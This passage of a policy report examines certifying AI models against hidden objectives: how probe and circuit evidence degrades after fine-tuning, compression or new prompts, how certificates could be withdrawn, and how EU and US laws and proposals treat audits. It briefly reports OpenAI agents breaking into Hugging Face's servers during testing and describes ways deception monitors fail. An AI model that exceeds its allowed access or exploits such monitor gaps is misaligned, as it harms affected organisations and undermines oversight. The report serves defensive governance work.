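Circuits can also change when a model is updated. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) studied how an irrelevant number in a prompt influences a model's estimates. Base models and their instruction-tuned versions shared about 65% of the connections in their circuits. But in the worst case, a circuit from the tuned model reproduced only 29% of the effect in the base model, compared with 92% for the base model's own circuit. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) reports finding accurate circuits throughout fine-tuning, although their components and connections changed. An assessor would probably have to find the circuit again after an update.

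Compression may harm sparse autoencoders more than it harms probes. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, rounded the weights of Gemma 2 2B to 7 bits each. The model became slightly better at predicting text, yet 18.7% of its active features no longer closely matched their original pattern. At 6 bits, only about half still matched closely. A company that checked only the compressed model's performance could miss this change.

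New instructions and tools change a model's activations without changing its weights. In von Klinski and colleagues' tests, an instruction to play a character made one deception probe perform worse than guessing. New tools can also lead to longer tasks, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with long texts and many-turn conversations. An assessor could copy the design of *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which runs one fixed probe on several retrained versions of a model and under different system prompts.

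These results suggest some default rules:

| Change | Do the weights change? | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|
| Different batch size or arithmetic precision | No | Keep the certificate |
| Compression | Yes | Repeat a sample of the tests, and more if the certificate relies on individual features |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Suspend the certificate until the assessor has rechecked every tool and repeated the search |
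| New system prompt | No | Keep the certificate only if its stated context allows the change |
| New tools or longer tasks | No | Test the new context before extending the certificate to it |

### How other schemes handle change

US aviation rules divide design changes into minor and major. eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* defines a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability or other characteristics that affect airworthiness. The manufacturer classifies its own change, and the FAA allows some manufacturers to approve minor ones before sending in the supporting data. CustomsMobile's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* states that a design needs a new type certificate if a change is so extensive that the design requires a substantially complete investigation.

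Common Criteria also separates minor changes from major ones. For a minor change to a certified product, the vendor analyses the security impact and the certification body can extend the certificate to the changed version. A major change requires a new evaluation, which can reuse earlier work. Certificates normally expire after five years.

A SOC 2 report describes a past period, so a later change makes it less useful but not wrong. Customers usually expect a new report each year. Managers may cover the months in between with a letter stating that nothing important has changed, but the auditor doesn't check the letter.

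Brundage and colleagues propose a stricter system for AI, in which every finding would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If one of these conditions changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed it. Companies would warn auditors of planned changes. Auditors would review governance once or twice a year, examine training runs, releases and incidents as they happened, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically.

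This fits AI better than a fixed expiry date, since a model can change the day after its audit. Deciding which changes are material is difficult, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus. An aircraft engineer can usually calculate how a heavier seat affects balance, but nobody can reliably tell from the size of a change in a model's weights whether it has given the model a new objective. Letting developers classify their own fine-tuning as minor would therefore be risky.

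Small changes can also add up. The FAA's *AC 21 101 1B* (2022) has a section on the cumulative effects of successive design changes. If each of ten updates lowered a probe's detection rate by two percentage points, the rate would fall from 95% to 75%, even though no single update looked serious. An assessor should therefore compare each version with the last fully assessed version.

### Withdrawing a certificate

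A certificate may also have to end because someone learns something new about an unchanged model. In aviation, the FAA can respond to an unsafe condition with a legally enforceable order called an airworthiness directive. According to eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the FAA issues one when the condition is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. A directive may require an inspection, a repair or limits on use, so the regulator doesn't always have to ground the aircraft.

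But a directive can be too weak. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. It grounded the fleet only after the second crash.

An equivalent for AI would need to reach every product built on the affected model, including fine-tuned versions. The certifier would have to keep a register of these products, and companies could keep an older certified version ready to replace a withdrawn one. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, withdrawing the certificate could warn users and stop regulated businesses from relying on it, but it couldn't recall copies already downloaded.

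A flaw in a test could affect many certificates at once. If certifiers had relied on the deception-probe detection rates that Cooney and colleagues later corrected, they would have had to reopen every assessment that used them, even though none of the models had changed.

### When models arrive faster than audits

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis. The search in the specimen certificate takes two teams 15 working days, so they would need 12 weeks to examine four models one after another. They would need 16 weeks if each search took 20 business days, the time the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations.

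More teams could work in parallel, but few people have the necessary skills. If several releases shared an underlying model, an assessor could examine that model fully and then concentrate on what training had changed in each release. Duan also found that information available before an update can help predict which probes will fail. When only 30% of the probes could be rechecked, his method found as many as 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler ways of choosing which to recheck. He recommends using it to decide what to retest first, not to replace retesting.

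The 72-hour audit that Seth and Sankarapu hope for would fit between releases, but it is a goal for 2028. Until then, a regulator that required a full interpretability audit of every new model would have to accept slower releases. It could reasonably accept the delay for large jumps in capability and allow a shorter check for minor updates, provided that the developer didn't decide which updates were minor.

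### Use before release

An audit on launch day may come too late, because developers use new models internally before releasing them, sometimes as agents with access to code and computing power. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use because a model can cause harm without reaching a customer. OpenAI's agents were still being tested when they broke into Hugging Face's servers in July.

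A regulator could require one check before a model first works as an agent outside a sealed test environment, and another before public release. OpenAI reviews its models in a similar order, before staff use and then before release, but no independent certifier makes the decision. The early check would have to be quick. The developer would still be training the model, so a certificate for one set of weights might last only days.

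It would therefore make more sense for the early certificate to cover the conditions of use: which systems the model can reach, who monitors it and how quickly staff can stop it. Assessors could still run probes on selected versions, refitting them after each substantial round of training. But they shouldn't tell the developer every score, or the same probes would be much less useful for the audit before release.

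## Laws and proposals that could make certification a condition of deployment

No current law appears to require interpretability evidence before a developer can release an AI model. A regulator that wanted to require a certificate about hidden objectives would need the power to impose an outside assessor, to block the release of a model that fails, and to require the assessor to examine the model's internals. Governments have begun to take the first two powers but have done much less about the third.

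### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial tests, and reduce the risks it finds. The developer does not need an outside assessor or permission to release the model.

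Since 2 August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts and ask for access to a model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A regulator worried about a hidden objective could use this power to gain access to a model's internals, but only after deciding to investigate. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps within the month.

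Signatories of the code of practice promise to have independent evaluators test models with systemic risk. They are exempt if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exemption could matter a great deal for interpretability, since so few people are qualified. The code mentions model organisms as a possible evaluation method, but doesn't require any test of a model's internals.

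Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, can "correctly interpret" the output. But as Seth and Sankarapu point out, it doesn't specify how faithful an interpretation must be or how anyone should check it. A heatmap showing which inputs seemed to matter could therefore be enough to comply.

The words "state of the art" in Article 55 may prove more important. If interpretability tests became normal practice among leading developers, the Commission could argue that an evaluation without them no longer met the standard. The tests could then become compulsory in the EU without a new law.

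### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must report what risks they assessed and how far they used outside assessors. The law doesn't require outside assessors, doesn't mention interpretability and gives the state no power to block a release.

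*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. It calls SB 53 a critical first step and says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. At present, the state would struggle to verify a developer's claim about a hidden objective because it would have little evidence beyond the developer's own report.

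An earlier California bill, SB 1047, was much stricter. It would have required outside audits and a means of shutting a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's SB 53. Ziosi also counts Illinois among the states with a framework inspired by SB 53.

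### The executive order and the White House accord

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

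The government has shown that it can stop a release, but it has not published the written requirements a model must meet, which a certifier would need to do its work. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to share information about the framework.

The accord of 29 September 2026, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is more open but weaker. Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls" and hire an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A committee of each company's board will review the auditors' reports. The accord adds that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

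Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the controls are supposed to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of models. An auditor could read "alignment" as a reason to look for hidden objectives, or could equally just confirm that the developer has a monitoring procedure, as in an ISO audit. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and announced no means of enforcing it. He also told reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", which doesn't suggest he expected auditors to study activations.

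In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. However, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly so that careless ones can't undercut careful ones. He has a commercial interest in such rules, but the allegations about SOC 2 reports suggest that he is right.

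### Bills before Congress

The most detailed U.S. federal text is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward in June 2026. It would require large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, to hire a government-licensed auditor twice a year. A fixed compute threshold could miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently.

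The auditor would get access to unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer could impose narrow security restrictions, but the auditor would have to describe any important limit on access in its report. If the auditor learned something that undermined an earlier favourable finding, it would have seven days to tell the government. These rules would solve many of the access problems that assessors face today.

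The draft's audit would cover the developer's safety framework and how well it manages risk, but would not certify a particular set of weights. The developer wouldn't need the auditor's approval to release a model. A developer that broke the audit rules could face costs of up to $1 million per violation per day, and a court could order it to comply. The draft also treats risk mitigation as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under that test, a model with some chance of a hidden objective could be acceptable if it were useful enough.

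The draft defines "AI interpretability" as the degree to which people can accurately understand, explain and evaluate how a model processes information and produces its outputs. The definition includes finding the causes of deceptive behaviour. But the draft uses the term mainly to direct a federal centre to study interpretability and support voluntary standards.

The draft's licensing rules could eventually have more effect. Each would-be auditor must submit a plan listing its methods and explaining how they will keep up with the technology. The centre's director sets minimum requirements for audits and must revoke a licence if an auditor's methods become obsolete. A director who thought interpretability was ready could therefore refuse to license firms that had no means of studying a model's internals. The audit rules expire after three years unless Congress renews them, so the regime would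 not have long to develop. During that time, the draft would override state laws aimed specifically at model development.

Another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, comes closer to making certification a condition of deployment. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. Developers could not release an advanced system until they took part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme, though they would not necessarily have to pass. They would also have to hand over code, training data and weights on request.

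Neither text is close to becoming law. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is deadlocked. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse.

| Instrument | Outside assessment? | Can it stop a release? | Interpretability or access to internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Only if the Commission decides to evaluate | Yes, after the Commission intervenes | The Commission can seek technical access |
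| EU code of practice | Yes, with exceptions | Not by itself | "Appropriate" access, with no compulsory test of internals |
| California's SB 53 | Optional, but the developer must disclose it | No | No |
| US executive order | Voluntary government access | Not on paper, but export controls have done so | Requirements not published |
| White House accord | Yes, but voluntary | No | Monitoring of "alignment", by unspecified means |
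| House draft | Yes, twice a year | No approval step, but fines and court orders | Defines interpretability and supports voluntary standards |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes, by the government | Yes, until the developer takes part | Code, data and weights on request |

### Comparing 21 instruments

Seth and Sankarapu examined the same problem more broadly. They listed 17 laws, codes and guidelines adopted since 2019 in 13 jurisdictions, including South Korea's AI Basic Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention. For comparison, they added four others, among them the vetoed SB 1047 and the developers' own safety frameworks.

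The "audit gap" for each instrument is the distance between two points on a scale of access to a model. The scale runs from behavioural tests through documents, partial access to internals and full access to the weights, up to the privileged access that a state can demand. The lower point, V, is the highest access that evaluators such as AISI and METR could routinely get under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. The upper point, A, is the access needed to produce the evidence that the instrument accepts. For example, if a law required evidence that needed partial access to internals but evaluators could only send prompts, the gap would be two steps.

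An instrument is green if V is at least as high as A, so that an outsider could check its claims. It is amber if V is too low but a known access arrangement could close the gap, and red if evaluators don't have the necessary access at scale. Of the 21 instruments, 16 are amber, three are red (SB 53, SB 1047 and the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems), and one, a United Nations resolution, has no rating. No instrument is green for all its claims. Only Singapore's AI Verify, a set of tests and questionnaires, is partly green, because most of what it covers can be measured from a model's behaviour.

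Seth and Sankarapu checked only four instruments against the original legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They acknowledge that deciding what access evaluators ought to have is partly a value judgement, and that they have no measurements over time to support their belief that the gap is widening. They also concede that part of the gap may be deliberate, because regulators often ask for a documented process when they know nobody can verify the outcome. As a check, they changed the ratings of the five most debatable amber instruments and still found a gap for claims about hidden objectives.

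SB 53 is rated red and Article 55 amber, although both have the same access level in the table. SB 53 is red because Seth and Sankarapu take it to require claims about the absence of hidden objectives, but the law only asks developers to disclose how they assess catastrophic risk. They also write that SB 53 has no civil penalties, but it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The ratings for V are also becoming outdated, since METR now has employee-like access at Anthropic. The exact counts are therefore not very reliable. The general finding is much more reliable, because none of the laws and proposals in the table above requires a test that could show whether a model has a hidden objective.

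### Proposals for a gate

In his 2025 essay on interpretability, Dario Amodei thought it was too early to know what a law should require of companies. By June 2026, he had changed his mind about regulation. He argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was the right policy while the risks were vague, but that models capable of serious cyberattacks now justify binding rules. He wants regulation modelled on that of the Federal Aviation Administration, including the power to block or reverse the release of a model that fails to meet high safety standards.

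Models above a compute threshold would have to be tested by a qualified third party. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorised and inspected. The power to block a model would be limited to these four risks, with protections against political favouritism.

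Amodei's list contains no interpretability requirement, although he helped popularise the idea of a brain scan for AI. The omission makes sense for cybersecurity and biological weapons, where testers can measure much of what a model can do. Loss of control is harder to test for, because a model with a hidden objective might pass every behavioural test. A deployment requirement based only on behavioural tests would also leave out aviation's practice of tracing requirements to the code.

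Anthropic has also drafted a bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. Safety advocates considered this weaker than the main bill already in Congress. It is also weaker than the proposal in Amodei's essay, under which the government would authorise private evaluators and could act on "unacceptable" risks. A qualified interpretability finding, such as a 28% chance of a hidden objective, would almost certainly not prove an imminent catastrophe. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

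Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for a standards body for AI. In earlier interviews he suggested an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. A standards body could be more useful to an interpretability certifier than a new power to block releases, because governments already have some ways to stop a model, but nobody has written the requirements a model should meet.

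Other companies are moving towards supporting mandatory checks before deployment. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft also wants governments to set safety standards and invest in the science and expertise needed to interpret the test results. A regulator with its own interpretability team would depend less on the developers' experts, but it would have to compete with those developers for staff.

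### Why require interpretability evidence now

The case for a requirement is that behavioural tests alone can't assure governments that people won't lose control of a model. If governments want that assurance, the law should also require another kind of evidence.

Seth and Sankarapu also argue that several pressures favour behavioural tests as evidence. Companies want to release models quickly, governments want their own industries to win, and behavioural tests are cheaper than studying a model's internals. Once one law accepts these tests as evidence, the next is likely to copy it. On this view, if lawmakers wait for interpretability to mature, the law could have no place for it when it does.

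Yin and colleagues probed models that reason before answering. In some cases the internal signal for refusing a dangerous request stayed strong through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply just before the answer. A tester who read only the answer would not see this drop. Internal evidence can therefore explain a failure, but the experiment is weaker support for requiring such evidence by law, since an ordinary test would have caught the harmful answer anyway.

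Requiring certification could also improve interpretability methods, because developers would have to give assessors access and each assessment would add to the evidence about which tools work. Amodei mentions the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is too late to manage them easily. If hidden objectives turned out to be common in much more capable models, a government that had waited for proof might have no trained assessors.

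### Objections and replies

Immature methods are the most serious obstacle. Auditing agents still miss most of the best-hidden behaviours, and competent analysts can disagree about the same circuit. A law that required models to pass would either set a meaningless standard or block nearly every deployment. Seth and Sankarapu reply that governments should respond by asking developers for more modest claims, not by accepting weak evidence for strong ones. Behavioural testing isn't mature either. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. Both replies are fair, but they support a duty to give access and report results, not yet a pass mark.

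A requirement would also slow releases, perhaps by weeks. Patients, businesses and researchers would wait longer for useful models, and security teams might wait for a model that could find flaws in their software before attackers did. Supporters can reply that much of the work could be done during training, and that a regulator could limit full assessments to models with much greater capabilities. The regulator could also let hospitals or security teams use a model under supervision while assessors finished their work. Some delay would remain, and it is easier to justify if the assessment has a real chance of changing the decision to deploy.

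Critics of regulation also fear that it would protect the largest companies. In October 2025 David Sacks, the investor Trump chose as his AI adviser, accused Anthropic of stoking fear to shape rules in its own favour. The direct cost of audits gives little support to this concern, since two limited audits a year at $600,000 each would take about a quarter of 1% of revenue from the smallest company that the House draft would require to hire an auditor. A stronger reason for concern is that large developers have interpretability teams and tools built for their own models, and could influence which tools became the standard. A public set of approved tools and government funding for assessors would help smaller competitors. Developers of open-weight models might have an advantage, because anyone can examine their models without special access.

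Sacks has also argued that heavy regulation could make the United States lose its lead over China. If Chinese developers were only a few months behind, even a short delay for each American model could matter, and an American law couldn't stop a Chinese company from using its models at home. But under rules from 2023, developers of AI services for the Chinese public generally have to complete a security assessment and register before launch. Chinese developers have advanced quickly despite these checks, though the checks focus largely on political content and so don't show that an interpretability test would be harmless. An American requirement could also apply to Chinese models sold in the United States. The argument from competition is strongest against a slow test that rarely finds anything and would be much weaker against a reliable one, since a country gains little by being first to release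 a model that its own developers can't control.

A certificate that gives false reassurance could be worse than none. Buyers might drop other safeguards, and a developer might cite the certificate in court after an accident. A law could reduce the danger by requiring certificates to state detection rates and exclusions, and by forbidding companies to weaken monitoring because they hold one. It should also make assessors face consequences for bad assessments. The U.S. House of Representatives draft would instead protect licensed auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they had engaged in wilful misconduct.

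Requiring certification before deployment could also give officials too much discretion. Few judges could tell whether a suspicious pattern in a model's activations was good evidence or a pretext for punishing a company the government disliked. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June showed how quickly a government can act without published criteria. Written pass marks, a second assessment and a right of appeal would help, but only if assessors can reproduce one another's results.

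### Pilots, procurement and insurance

Governments have options between requiring certification and doing nothing. One is the voluntary six-part pilot that Seth and Sankarapu propose. Evaluators that already test models before release, such as AISI, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI, would run it for two or three years to see whether independent teams could reproduce internal evidence.

Such a pilot might leave other countries reliant on foreign assessors, because most of these evaluators are based in Britain or the United States. Publishing the details could also help attackers, because an experiment that finds the components behind a model's refusals shows which ones to disable. Evaluators could publish the scores and keep the exact locations of those components confidential. The bigger weakness is that a developer with something to hide could decline to take part.

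Government procurement rules would give developers a commercial reason to seek certification. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that US agencies prefer more interpretable systems for high-stakes uses. An agency could start without ranking models, by buying only from developers that let an assessor examine their models and publish the result, whatever it was. A developer could still release a model without the examination, but would lose government sales. The rule would directly protect only the agency's own uses, and it would work best when the government is a large customer.

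Insurance would put a price on audit evidence. If a hidden objective would cost an insurer $100 million, and the insurer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has one, the expected loss is $1 million. With the best AuditBench tool, a clean audit would lower the insurer's estimate of that chance to about 0.4% and the expected loss by $600,000, which might pay for the audit. At the success rate on the hardest models, the estimate would fall only to about 0.8%, and the expected loss would fall by $200,000, which is less than the cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe.

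AIUC already combines certification with insurance for AI agents, but its tests concern behaviour. Insurers have no record of losses from hidden objectives to base prices on. They also cap payouts, and a catastrophe could cost more than any policy covers, so a developer would have too little reason to pay for evidence about the worst outcomes. Insurance therefore suits ordinary commercial failures much better than loss of control.

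A legislature could combine these approaches in stages. It could first require the largest developers to give assessors access to their models' internals and to publish the results, with no pass mark. Regulators could still act on a serious finding, as they could on any other evidence of danger. The law could allow a pass mark only after independent teams had detected problems at a stated rate, with few false alarms, in models where they had not planted the problems themselves. Developers would then know in advance what would make passing compulsory, and researchers would have a target.
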